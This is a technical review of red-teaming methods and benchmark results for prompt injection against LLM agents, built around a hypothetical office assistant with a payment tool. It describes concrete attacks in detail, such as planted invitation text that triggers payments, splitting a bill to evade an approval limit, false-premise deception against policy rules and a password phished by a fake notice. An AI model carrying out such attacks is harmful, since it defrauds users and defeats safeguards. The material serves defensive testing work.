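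These defences also make agents complete fewer user tasks. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Progent lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo. But on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of user tasks, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the same two models without it. Progent's low ASR there is therefore little evidence of security.

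AutoDojo was not given the user's request or the name of the defence, but it had the agent's domain, the general families of defence, the document that would carry the attack text, the tool calls that make up the attacker's goal, and the success check. The rise from 0% to 28.0% therefore required no inside knowledge of PIGuard or the user's plans, but some of it may come from access to the document, which allowed AutoDojo to imitate a bill.

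Against PIGuard, AutoDojo reached 26.0% after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain came from good seeds and the first couple of rewrites. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of runs, and the best of them reached 18.1%.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model, and AutoDojo's gains on other models were smaller. Against PIGuard, it raised ASR from 0% to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0% to 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Against weak defences, AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required its text to differ from every seed, even if a seed already worked well.

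### Requests that leave the decision to outside content

The user's wording also affects the score. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the agent must find out from outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a request to change an address to one the user gives. Others name the action but leave out details, such as a request to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. The most open requests don't name the action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list.

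With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of scenarios with fully specified requests, 63.9% of those with an open detail and 87.5% of those with an open action. The filters appeared to remove this difference, but it reappeared under AutoDojo. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified scenarios and 54.2% of those with an open action. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says, an attacker only has to add an item to the document. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% in every group.

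The highest figures come from a small sample. Only four of the 57 user tasks leave the action open, which gives 24 scenarios, so 54.2% is 13 of them. None of the four is in the Travel environment, where attacks are hardest, and that alone would raise the group's average. AgentDyn has 12 such tasks and supports the finding in two of its three environments. In the third, which covers everyday errands, all three groups exceeded 66% on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. Ma and colleagues think this is because the agent reads much the same content there whatever the user asks.

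An average ASR therefore depends partly on the mix of requests in the suite. Travel consists mostly of fully specified requests. The office assistant's users will often make requests that leave the action open, such as "deal with my unread mail", so a suite with few such requests could make the assistant look safer than it is.

### How much revision adds on newer models

The difference between fixed and revised attacks is much larger on web pages. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pages with planted instructions, most of which a deployed browser agent had come across on real websites. They first replayed the original texts on 1,024 tasks. If an attack failed, one language model analyzed the run for the cause and another rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts in all.

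| Agent's model | Original text, one attempt | Up to 64 attempts with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The two columns differ in the number of attempts as well as in revision, and Chen and colleagues do not report what 64 repetitions of the original text would have achieved. If every task had the same 0.49% chance of success on GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts would break about 27% of tasks. This is an upper limit, because the figure is lower if the chances differ between tasks. Doubling the original rate to allow for luck raises the limit to about 47%, so repetition alone cannot explain the observed 65.23%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a limit of 73%, far above the observed 30.66%, so the experiment cannot show how much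 of that increase came from revision.

The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Some goals required only that the agent give the user a false answer, while others required it to change files, messages or accounts. On Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the goal was a false answer and 7.90% of tasks where it was a change. On GPT-5.5, they succeeded on 81.43% and 28.52%.

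Most of AgentDojo's attacker goals require such changes, which may be one reason revision achieves less there on recent models. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5 with DRIFT in place, ASR rose only from 0.3% to 1.5%. DRIFT may account for part of the difference between this result and the 78.81% on web pages.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* falls in between. It covers 80 AgentDojo scenarios and compares two ways of revising an attack. GCG needs the model's weights and swaps small pieces of text to make the attacker's desired response more likely. TAP needs only the agent's responses. An attacking model proposes several variants, a second model scores them, and the search continues from the best. Both methods assume that the attacker knows the agent's tools. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded in about 45% of tests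 and GCG in about 24%. Choosing GCG's swaps at random worked just as well as calculating them.

On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only 4.7% of tests, but at least one of its four separate attacks succeeded in 30% of scenarios. The attacking model had developed these general attacks on a sample of tasks, without knowing what the user would ask. Attacks tailored to one exact task had nearly the same success rate per test, 4.5%, but at least one succeeded in only about 14% of scenarios.

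These results also show how an adaptive test can produce a misleadingly low score. When the researchers used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the general attacks, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Some attacking models refused to write attacks, and a few wrote texts that warned the target about the attack. A tester who sees almost no successes should read a sample of the attacks before concluding that the agent resisted them.

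Reusing revised attacks on another target is also risky. Texts that GCG developed on Qwen3-4B kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. TAP's general attacks on GPT-5, developed in three AgentDojo environments, never worked in the fourth, Travel. The attacks that raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% carried over to new environments, so testers cannot assume either outcome. A revised attack becomes a fixed attack again once a tester saves and replays it, so its score has the same ambiguities.

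### What model developers report

Developers of the underlying models publish both kinds of result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, has separate sections for an outside red-teaming benchmark and for adaptive attackers. The card for Opus 4.8 also gives results with and without safeguards. In browser tests, VentureBeat reports, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A builder who uses the same model through a different product may not have those safeguards, and should expect a success rate closer to 31.5%.

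The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, Opus 5's ASR within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

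OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers less. According to VentureBeat, its only section on prompt injection reports robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The score is also inverted, so higher is better. The original texts that Chen and colleagues replayed on the same model were also known attacks, but on web pages, and the model's robustness score against them would have been 99.5%.

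## Writing test cases from an agent's tool list and system prompt

A generator that reads the office assistant's tool list can write the test that AgentDojo lacks, in which a calendar invitation leads to a payment. The steps below follow SIRAJ (Zhou et al.), which starts from the tools and works towards specific harms.

### From tools to tests

1. Read the tools. For each one, note what content it brings in, what it can change and which values it needs.
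2. Discard the risk categories that cannot apply. Zhou and colleagues start with seven: leaking sensitive data, loss of property, misinformation, physical harm, breaches of law or ethics, harmful code, and loss of availability. GPT-5 drops those that an agent's tools could not bring about. The office assistant neither writes nor runs code, so harmful code goes.
3. List specific harmful outcomes in each remaining category. "Loss of property" is too vague to test. For the office assistant it could mean paying a stranger, paying a settled bill again, or paying ten times the amount due.
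4. Write several tests for each outcome, with different tool sequences and different sources of harm.
5. Run the tests, with a success check for each outcome. For a payment to a stranger, the check looks for the stranger's account in the simulated ledger.
6. Revise the tests that failed, using the trajectories to see why, and run them again.

Step 4 might produce these tests for a payment to a stranger.

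| User's task | Source of harm | Expected tool sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Go through tomorrow's meetings and settle whatever is open | Note in an invitation | Read calendar, pay invoice |
| Pay the bills that came in this week | Email with changed account details | Read email, pay invoice |
| Pay a supplier, using the bank details on its website | Altered web page | Read email, open web page, pay invoice |
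| Pay a made-up bill | The user | Pay invoice |

The last test has a malicious user, as do about half of SIRAJ's tests. A builder who only wants to test attacks that arrive through outside content can leave out the tests with malicious users.

Zhou and colleagues asked for six outcomes per category and five tests per outcome. With four categories, the office assistant would get 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 tests. These tests may not cover all twelve routes from outside content to harm, because the procedure starts from the harms, whereas ASPIRE maps the routes first.

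A tester can also start from sequences of tool calls. The generator in *Who Tests the Testers?* first lists realistic sequences, then identifies ways each could go wrong. The agent might find two suppliers with the same name and silently choose one, pay an amount taken from an outdated bill, or never check that a payment went through. The generator also varies how much the user has delegated, up to users who have waived the right to confirm a choice. It is designed to find accidents, but an attacker could exploit the same weak points, for example by registering a company under a supplier's name.

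Generated tests need checking before anyone counts their results. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to business software, rejected 1,516 generated scenarios. Some named tools that did not exist, some conflicted with records already in the simulated accounts, and some had descriptions that the attacking model could not use. An attack on the office assistant that depends on an invented "approve payment" tool will always fail, making the assistant look safer than it is. *AgentRedBench* also starts each experiment with two harmless scenarios, sending an email and a Slack message, to confirm that the test software and the judge work.

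### What SIRAJ's generator sees

Zhou and colleagues write the generation step as a formula:

tᵢ = G(r, c, U, {t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁})

The generator G, which is GPT-5 in the experiments, receives the harmful outcome r, the risk category c, the agent's tools U and all the tests it has already written for that outcome, and returns the next test, tᵢ. Its instructions require each new test to differ from the earlier ones in its tool sequence or in what is malicious in the agent's surroundings.

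A test contains the user's request, the content to load into the simulated accounts, a label for whether any of that content is malicious, and the tool sequence the generator expects. The label and sequence make it easier for the generator to check whether its next test would repeat an earlier one. If it had already written a test for the office assistant in which an email leads to a payment, it would have to try something else, such as an invitation or a longer sequence through a web page.

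SIRAJ's generator reads the definitions of the tools and of the data behind them, along with seven example tests, but not the agent's system prompt. Leaving out the prompt lost little in the experiments, because every agent ran on one of two general-purpose prompts that said nothing about a particular job. But the office assistant's prompt might require the employee's approval for payments above $500. The tool definitions would show that a payment takes a payee and an amount, but would give the generator no reason to try two payments of $400, each below the limit.

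### How much variety the earlier tests add

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 combine 12 toolkits, with 123 tools in total, into 16 agents, such as one for social media and travel. They tested each agent on four risk categories, and SIRAJ generated 30 tests for each of the 64 pairs of agent and category, for 1,920 tests. They compared SIRAJ with Agent-SafetyBench, a static benchmark that had 429 tests for these agents and was also the source of the toolkits and risk categories.

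| Source of the tests | Total tests | Distinct tool sequences per agent and category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 429 | 5.8 |
| Generator, one step | 1,920 | 15.6 |
| Generator, outcomes first | 1,920 | 18.3 |
| SIRAJ: outcomes first, earlier tests shown | 1,920 | 28.4 |

SIRAJ's average of 28.4 is almost five times the static benchmark's 5.8, mostly because SIRAJ has more tests. When Zhou and colleagues randomly cut SIRAJ's tests to 429, the same number as the benchmark, its average fell to 6.6, a lead of about 14%. Even with no repeated sequences, that average could not have been much higher, because 429 tests spread over 64 pairs is about 6.7 per pair.

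Each of the three generators wrote 30 tests per pair, which makes them easier to compare. Listing the outcomes first raised the number of distinct sequences from 15.6 to 18.3. Showing the generator its earlier tests raised it to 28.4, out of a maximum of 30. A generator that isn't shown its earlier tests therefore repeats itself often, but this becomes obvious only in a large set of tests. A builder who wants only a few tests per category would get nearly as much variety from a good static benchmark with the right tools.

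The number of outcomes requested also matters. Thirty tests written in one step covered 6.68 distinct outcomes on average, so asking for only six outcomes does not increase that number. Zhou and colleagues found that it kept rising as they asked for more outcomes, up to 15. For the office assistant, a builder could ask for 15 outcomes and write two tests for each, which gives the same 30 tests as six outcomes with five tests each.

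This count covers the planned sequences of tool calls, which may differ from the calls the agent makes. Zhou and colleagues compared the two in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini. The agent completed the whole planned sequence in 63.5% of these attacks and made at least 80% of the planned calls in most of the rest. The plans are therefore a fair guide to the agent's behaviour when an attack works. But if the office assistant ignores the planted note, a test of the route from calendar to payment tests only the calendar tool. The count also doesn't show how many attack techniques were tested, since 28 different sequences can all rely on the same wording trick.

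### Revising the tests that fail

About half of Zhou and colleagues' tests succeeded without revision against agents built on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and about two thirds succeeded against o4-mini, another OpenAI model from 2025. An attacking model then revised the failed tests up to three times, choosing from a list of strategies such as adding urgency, citing an authority or using technical jargon. Each revision had to keep the original test's risk category, harmful outcome, tool sequence and intent. Without that rule, the model could have succeeded by replacing a hard test with an easy one.

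Zhou and colleagues measured the value of feedback by giving DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, the same failed tests with different amounts of information about earlier attempts. The table shows the share of initially refused tests that succeeded within three revisions.

| What the attacking model saw | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original test | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
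| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its earlier attempts and the agent's trajectories | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The attacking model scored 5 to 8 points higher when it saw the trajectories as well as its earlier attempts. The gain was modest, at 8 to 15 tests per model, but it appeared on all three. Most of the successes did not need trajectories. On GPT-5, rewriting each refused test three times, independently, produced a successful attack for 45.7% of them, so a builder without access to trajectories can still learn a lot by rewording tests.

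In *AgentRedBench*, the attacker makes up to five attempts and reads the judge's explanation after each one. These retries helped most when the agent had nearly done what the attacker wanted but used the wrong phrase or destination, and least when the agent refused to call any tool that changes something. Another revision may well succeed if the office assistant pays the right amount to the wrong account. But if it never pays anything it reads about in an invitation, the tester should probably use the remaining attempts on another route.

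SIRAJ's revisions can also change the user's instructions, which an outside attacker who controls only an email could not do. One published example begins with a user who tells the agent to complete any account verification requested by email, even if that means giving out the password. After the first attempt failed, the attacking model rewrote the fake security notice and changed the user's instruction to require immediate compliance. The agent sent the password on the third attempt.

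In tests with malicious outside content, SIRAJ's best attacking model succeeded on 48.9% of the tests the agent had refused. Some of those successes may have depended on changes to the user's request, so the rate is probably lower for an attacker who can only write emails. A builder who assumes the user is honest should keep the user's task unchanged and let the attacking model revise only the planted text.

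### A smaller attacking model

Revising each failed test three times takes a lot of compute when the attacking model is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion, to do the same job.

The researchers first assembled 200 practice agents running on GPT-5-mini and had DeepSeek-R1 attack them. DeepSeek-R1 had to reason in four parts: what the test is meant to do, why earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use now, and how to apply them. The small model then learned to imitate 1,950 successful attacks, including a summary of the reasoning behind each. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for successful attacks, for staying faithful to the original test and for keeping to the four-part format.

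The table averages each attacker's success on refused tests over five targets: the three models with an ordinary prompt, and GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with a safety prompt.

| Attacking model | Average success on refused tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unstructured reasoning | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four-part reasoning | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on four-part reasoning | 51.2% |

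Training doubled the small model's success rate, which then matched its teacher's. The trained model also wrote about a third as much text per test as the ordinary DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.5 points just from an instruction to reason in four parts. A builder who tests one agent occasionally can get most of the benefit from that instruction, without training a model.

The small model did worst on unfamiliar tools. It beat DeepSeek-R1 on twelve of the 16 agents but was weaker on the other four, which had only tools absent from its training. Training still raised its success rate on those four by 18.7 points. The groups are small, with about 100 tests and even fewer refusals in each, but a weakness on new tools matters because the method is meant to test whatever tools an agent has. If the office assistant's payment tool is unlike anything in the training data, the builder should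 run the larger model on at least some of the failed tests.

The safety prompt told the agent to refuse risky actions, suggest a safer way or obtain the user's consent. On GPT-5-mini, it cut the share of tests that succeeded without revision from about 50% to about 26%. After three revisions by the trained attacker, 53.8% had succeeded under the safety prompt and 74.7% under the ordinary prompt. On o4-mini, 73.1% had succeeded under the safety prompt and 88.0% under the ordinary one.

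These results may overstate how well the safety prompt works, because it names the same seven risk categories that Zhou and colleagues used to write the tests. Someone building a real agent cannot list every harm in advance. But the agents' models also ran at their lowest reasoning effort to save money, and newer models resist attacks better. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents, though the comparisons between attackers are likely to stay valid for longer.

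### Attacks built from an agent's written rules

SIRAJ leaves out the system prompt, where many builders put their rules. By contrast, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAFT, a system that reads an agent's written policy and looks for ways around it. The attacker is a customer who talks to a customer-service agent to get something the rules forbid. CRAFT does not plant text in emails, so its success rates do not carry over to indirect prompt injection, but its way of reading rules does.

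Four language-model components share the work:

- The PolicyAnalyzer copies out the passages of the policy that bear on the customer's request.
- The DeceptionPlanner chooses a false premise that would make the request allowable.
- The AvoidanceAdvisor lists true facts that the customer should not mention.
- The DialogueExecutor holds the conversation and adjusts to the agent's replies.

Suppose the customer's plans have changed and they want to cancel a flight, but the ticket does not allow it. The policy makes an exception for insured passengers with a medical reason. CRAFT's customer would claim to be ill and insured, and would not mention the ticket type or the change of plans.

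The test cases come from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with an airline and a shop. Nakash and colleagues looked for requests that break the airline's rules by running an agent without those rules on all 50 airline tasks. They compared its actions with the correct ones and inspected the differences by hand, which left 20 tasks. A builder can do the same with the office assistant by removing its rules, running ordinary tasks, and checking which forbidden actions it takes.

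Each attack ran four times on each of the 20 airline tasks, with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent.

| Attack | ASR per test | ASR@4 |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Claiming that a new policy has replaced the old one | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insisting | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| "Do Anything Now", a stock jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

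The stock jailbreak was less effective than simply asking. An agent that resists it may still break its rules for a customer with a plausible story, so a low success rate for stock attacks is weak evidence that the agent will follow its rules.

The agent's policy is in its system prompt, so CRAFT also provides part of the missing comparison between attackers with and without the prompt. When Nakash and colleagues removed the PolicyAnalyzer, ASR fell from 70.0% to 55.0%, a gap of only 12 runs out of 80. This is still the clearest sign so far that reading an agent's instructions makes an attack more persuasive. Removing the DeceptionPlanner instead lowered ASR to 46.6%, little better than a plain request, so knowing the rules was of little use without a plan for getting around them.

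The advantage also varied by model. Over all 25 pairings of five attacking models with five agent models, CRAFT averaged 61.1% on the airline tasks, compared with 46.7% for a plain request. CRAFT made almost no difference when GPT-4o attacked an agent built on DeepSeek-V3, with 53.8% compared with 52.5% for a plain request.

CRAFT did much worse in the shop. Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must check a customer's secret token before changing an order, and a token-checking tool that always returned failure. With GPT-4o as the attacker, CRAFT's ASR ranged from 2.5% on GPT-4o to 31.7% on Qwen2.5-70B, compared with 0% and 18.3% for a plain request. One likely reason is that the rule had no exceptions for an attacker to claim. The airline's rules have exceptions that depend on facts about the customer, and an agent that doesn't look those facts up has to take the customer's word.

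The office assistant's rules could be read the same way. If payments above $500 need approval unless the employee has paid the supplier before, a tester can write at least two tests. In one, an email splits an $800 bill in two. In the other, a stranger posing as an existing supplier that has changed banks sends an invoice. The employee is honest here, so the false premise is in the planted document.

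Nakash and colleagues assume that the attacker has read the whole policy. This is realistic for an airline that publishes its rules but less so for an office assistant with private instructions. CRAFT also does not learn from one conversation to the next, so an attacker who revised the plan after each failure might do better.

### What working tools ask for

Testing tools differ in how they obtain the configuration. Strands Agents is a software kit for building agents. The *Red teaming quickstart* in its documentation describes a generator that reads the system prompt and tools directly from the agent's code, works out which risk categories are relevant, and writes a goal and a success criterion for each case. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* lists seven categories, one of which covers actions that the tools allow but the rules forbid, such as splitting a request to stay under a limit.

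Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, relies on a description that the agent's builder writes in a field called "purpose". The example in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the agent's features, the data it can and cannot access, its users, its security measures and typical identifiers such as patient numbers. The builder can also add individual rules, each of which gets its own tests, and separate descriptions for different kinds of user. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls these details the most important part of the configuration, because Promptfoo uses them both to write attacks and to judge the results. If the office assistant's builder leaves out that it can pay invoices, the attacks may not test payments and the judge may not flag an improper one.

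| Generator | Tools | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| SIRAJ | Read directly | Not used |
| CRAFT | Not used | Full policy |
| Strands | Read directly | Read from the system prompt |
| Promptfoo | Described by the builder | Described by the builder |
| Microsoft's test for prohibited actions | Tool list and the builder's descriptions | Supplied by the builder |

The test in the last row belongs to Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*. According to its documentation, the test works only in English and covers only a single exchange. The service supports only agents hosted on Microsoft's platform and does not support custom function calls, so it could not test an office assistant with its own payment function.

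When nobody can supply a description of the agent, Promptfoo can build one by questioning the agent. According to Promptfoo's *Target Discovery*, a program sends the agent questions about its purpose, limits, tools and users until the program has a usable profile. A builder who already has the configuration could run the same program to test how much the office assistant tells a stranger.

The tools also let the builder choose what the attacker sees after each attempt. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* explains that once the builder turns on tracing for red teaming, compatible attack methods receive a summary of the agent's tool calls and errors by default. To imitate an outsider, the builder has to turn this summary off for the attacker, but can leave it on for the judge.

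Generated tests also need success criteria that someone can check. Strands Agents' *Writing custom cases* recommends putting a unique string in the agent's instructions and counting a leak only if the string appears in a reply. Every scenario in *AgentRedBench*'s final set specifies a string, web address or destination for the judge to look for. For the office assistant, "sends confidential information to an outsider" would become "sends the project code in this file to this address". Specific criteria leave model judges less room for error.

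Builders can also keep a good set of generated tests as a fixed suite. Strands can store generated cases and run them against a later version of the agent. On a larger scale, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) generates cases for a family of personal agents and keeps some of them as a fixed benchmark. But if the office assistant later gets a tool for signing contracts, none of the saved tests will use it, so the builder has to run the generator again.

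When a run finds nothing, the agent may have resisted the attacks, or the testing tool may never have reached a weakness. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the testing tools. It has 46 scenarios in 10 existing open-source applications, including an email assistant and a banking assistant, and its own programs check whether an attack really broke a rule. Four tools are connected to it, including Promptfoo, the only one used in the two preliminary case studies. A builder can run a smaller check by weakening a copy of the office assistant, for example by telling it to pay any invoice it finds. If the generator still reports no successful attacks, the tests are at fault.

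## Searching the routes from untrusted content to harmful actions

A tool list shows what the office assistant can do, but most harm takes at least two tools. The calendar tool cannot move money, so an attack hidden in a stranger's invitation works when the agent reads the invitation with that tool and acts on it with the payment tool. *AgentRedBench* notes that earlier tests had largely left out attacks in which the agent reads from one service and writes to another. Several methods now look for such sequences of tools first and then write the attack text.

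### Drawing the routes as a graph

In a route graph, each tool is a point, and an arrow from tool A to tool B means A's result could supply something B needs. To draw one for the office assistant, the builder lists what each tool needs and what it returns or changes. The builder can leave out the time-zone converter.

| Tool | Needs | Returns or changes | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Nothing | Messages with links, dates and payment details | Read calendar, open web page, send email, share file, pay invoice |
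| Read calendar | A date | Invitations and event IDs | Open web page, send email, share file, delete event, pay invoice |
| Open web page | A link | Page text | Read calendar, send email, share file, pay invoice |
| Send email | A recipient and a text | A new message | Read email |
| Share file | A file name and a recipient | Someone's access to a file | None |
| Delete event | An event ID | The calendar | None |
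| Pay invoice | A payee and an amount | The account balance | None |

The builder then traces every route to a tool that can do harm, starting from content that outsiders can write. All twelve routes counted earlier remain, but some require extra steps. Deleting an event requires an ID that only the calendar returns, so an attack that starts in an email has to make the assistant read the calendar first. Sharing a file requires a file name, and no tool lists the files, so the attacker has to know a name or get the assistant to find one in an email. A generator that ignores these requirements will write attacks that cannot succeed.

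The graph also shows that a reading tool can supply data to steal. A web page might get the assistant to look up tomorrow's appointments and email them to a stranger. The arrow from "send email" back to "read email" forms a loop. If a web page gets the assistant to send the employee a note, the assistant may read that note the next day as a message from the employee's own account.

### Finding routes in an agent's code

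The loop through the inbox is what *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) calls an indirect dependency, in which one tool stores something that another tool later reads. In a direct dependency, one tool's output becomes another's input. A builder can usually find direct dependencies in the declared configuration. Indirect ones are harder because a tool's description may not mention that the tool saves its results.

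ChainFuzzer therefore also reads the tools' source code. It looks for tools that pass their input to a dangerous function, such as one that runs a command, and works backwards to the tools that could supply that input. A language model then discards tool sequences that no realistic task would need. When Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining sequences by hand, every link was correct in 91.5% of them.

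ChainFuzzer was tested on 20 popular open-source agents, which had 998 tools in total and ran on GPT-5.1. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them, and 302 required more than one tool. Without the step that extracts sequences, it found 63, the number of single-tool vulnerabilities. This drop was nearly guaranteed, because a search limited to single tools cannot find the others. The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities are the more important result, because testing these agents one tool at a time would have missed them.

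Someone who can only send the employee an email could not exploit most of these vulnerabilities. In 225 of the 365, the attack came from a malicious user, and in the other 140 it came from outside content. ChainFuzzer also wrote user requests that led the agent through the intended sequence, and repaired each request until the agent followed the sequence five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, agents completed the intended sequence in 27% of runs before the repairs and 95% afterwards. With an ordinary request from an employee, the rate would probably be closer to 27%, so an attack on a real route can fail because the agent never takes that route.

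*AgentLens* (2026) also builds its graph from prompts, configuration files and code, and attaches the agent's safeguards to it, including permission checks and requests for human approval. It removes routes contained in longer ones and ranks the rest before a language model writes the attacks. On the office assistant's graph, a rule that payments above $500 need approval would be attached to every arrow into "pay invoice".

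### How ASPIRE searches

ASPIRE, the system built by He and colleagues, works from the agent's specification, without its source code. Before the first attack, it reads the agent's role, tools and data sources. For each place where outsiders can write, it finds the tools that read from that place. It then identifies the tools that can change something and draws candidate routes to them from the outsiders' content. It also lists possible consequences and attack methods, including both common tricks and methods specific to the agent.

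The researchers call the result a behaviour graph. A typical route runs from a data source through a reading tool to the agent's planning, and from there to an action and its effect. Each arrow has a status, such as untested, supported or blocked, and a record of the runs that status is based on. In the published example, text planted in a calendar reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two. A confirmation step blocked another branch, and the branch to the agent's memory was still untested.

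Each test starts as a combination of three things, written (C, M, E):

- **Consequence:** what should go wrong, such as a payment to a stranger.
- **Method:** how the planted text disguises the request, for example as a routine bookkeeping entry.
- **Environment:** where the text goes, such as a meeting invitation.

A separate language model turns the combination into a user request and a text to plant. Separating the choice of what to test from the wording keeps the search from just rewording one attack.

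Two language models propose the combinations. Each can suggest up to eight tests per round for eight rounds, so a run has at most 128 tests. The explore model looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved, and it normally reserves one test per round for a consequence it invents itself. The exploit model starts from consequences that have already occurred and checks how far the weakness extends. For example, if an invitation led to a false payment, it might try the same method in an email or a different method in the invitation. It generally changes one thing at a time and skips combinations that have already succeeded.

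Under fixed rules, a test succeeds only if the agent called the relevant tool with suitable arguments, the intended effect occurred, and the trajectory links that effect to the planted text. A language model analyzes the trajectory to find where a failed attack stopped, but its analysis can't change the result. The diagnosis guides the next test. For example, if the agent planned a payment but didn't make it, the next user request might give the agent clearer permission to finish the job.

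ASPIRE also saves lessons for later runs. One is to avoid trying a different method in the same place after the agent has refused. Switching methods this way failed in all 23 recorded attempts in Slack but in only 14 of 22 in Banking, so the lesson may not hold everywhere.

### What ASPIRE found

He and colleagues tested ASPIRE in AgentDojo's four environments and the three in AgentDyn, without using either benchmark's user tasks or attacker goals. They compared it with a general-purpose attacking agent and two published methods, AgentXploit and *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash was both the attacking model and the agent's model. The table shows ASR per test.

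| Attacker | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| VeriGrey | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentXploit | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| General-purpose agent | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ASPIRE's rate depends heavily on the attacking model. On AgentDojo, it was between 23.9% and 26.5% with three other attacking models. The 52.4% rate also depended on lessons from earlier runs, and it was 45.0% without them.

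Across the seven environments, ASPIRE found 96 distinct vulnerabilities, each a different combination of consequence, method and environment. The cost of model usage was between $0.23 and $2.00 per vulnerability, depending on the attacking model and the benchmark. He and colleagues report that ASPIRE reached 98.4% of tools, counting only those that read content (60 of 61). Its successful attacks used 52 of the 90 tools that can change something, or 57.8%.

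The number of distinct vulnerabilities depends partly on how ASPIRE names the consequences. Its published map of the Banking environment lists 13 confirmed cases, which involve six consequences but only four tools and two places to plant text. "Unauthorized password reset" and "complete account lockout takeover" count as separate consequences, although both use the password tool and text planted in the same bill can cause either. A builder who fixed that route might remove several of the 96 vulnerabilities at once.

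Even so, some of the findings would be hard to get from a tool list alone. In one Slack test, the planted text was in the name of a channel with no messages. The agent listed the channels, treated the name as a record of a new team member, and invited an outsider to the workspace. A builder who marked only messages and web pages as outside content would have missed this.

### Why ASPIRE's lead is hard to interpret

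ASPIRE chose its own user tasks and goals, while the methods it was compared with kept the benchmark's, so their success rates measure different things. Suppose two of the office assistant's twelve routes are vulnerable, and attacks on them succeed 80% of the time. A tester who runs ten attacks on every route will succeed in about 16 of 120 tests, or 13%. A tester who tries each route twice and spends the other 96 tests on variations of the two vulnerable routes will succeed in about 80 of 120, or 67%. The second rate is higher because more of the tests target vulnerable routes, even though the assistant is equally vulnerable and the attacks are equally good in both cases.

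ASPIRE also writes the user's request. In the Slack example, the user asked the agent to look for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks, which is close to asking for what the attacker wanted. For purchases, refunds and some changes to code repositories, ASPIRE's instructions require a request that authorises that kind of action. Ma and colleagues found that open-ended requests make even a fixed attack more successful, so part of ASPIRE's lead may come from the user requests it writes.

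To help separate these effects, one experiment could run AgentDojo's generic attack with ASPIRE's user requests, and another could run ASPIRE's methods with AgentDojo's original requests and goals. He et al. report neither. A vulnerability can still be real if it depends on a user request that helps the attack, since an employee may well ask the office assistant to settle whatever is open. But the 52.4% figure does not show how often such requests occur.

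The earlier methods were also tested on a more resistant model than the ones they were built for. When He and colleagues used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as both attacker and agent, VeriGrey reached 67.8% of the attacker's goals on AgentDojo. That figure counts a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds, so it isn't directly comparable to 0.7% per test. With VeriGrey's usual budget of 100 runs for an average of 8.7 goals, a 0.7% success rate would reach at most about 8% of the goals. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the newer model.

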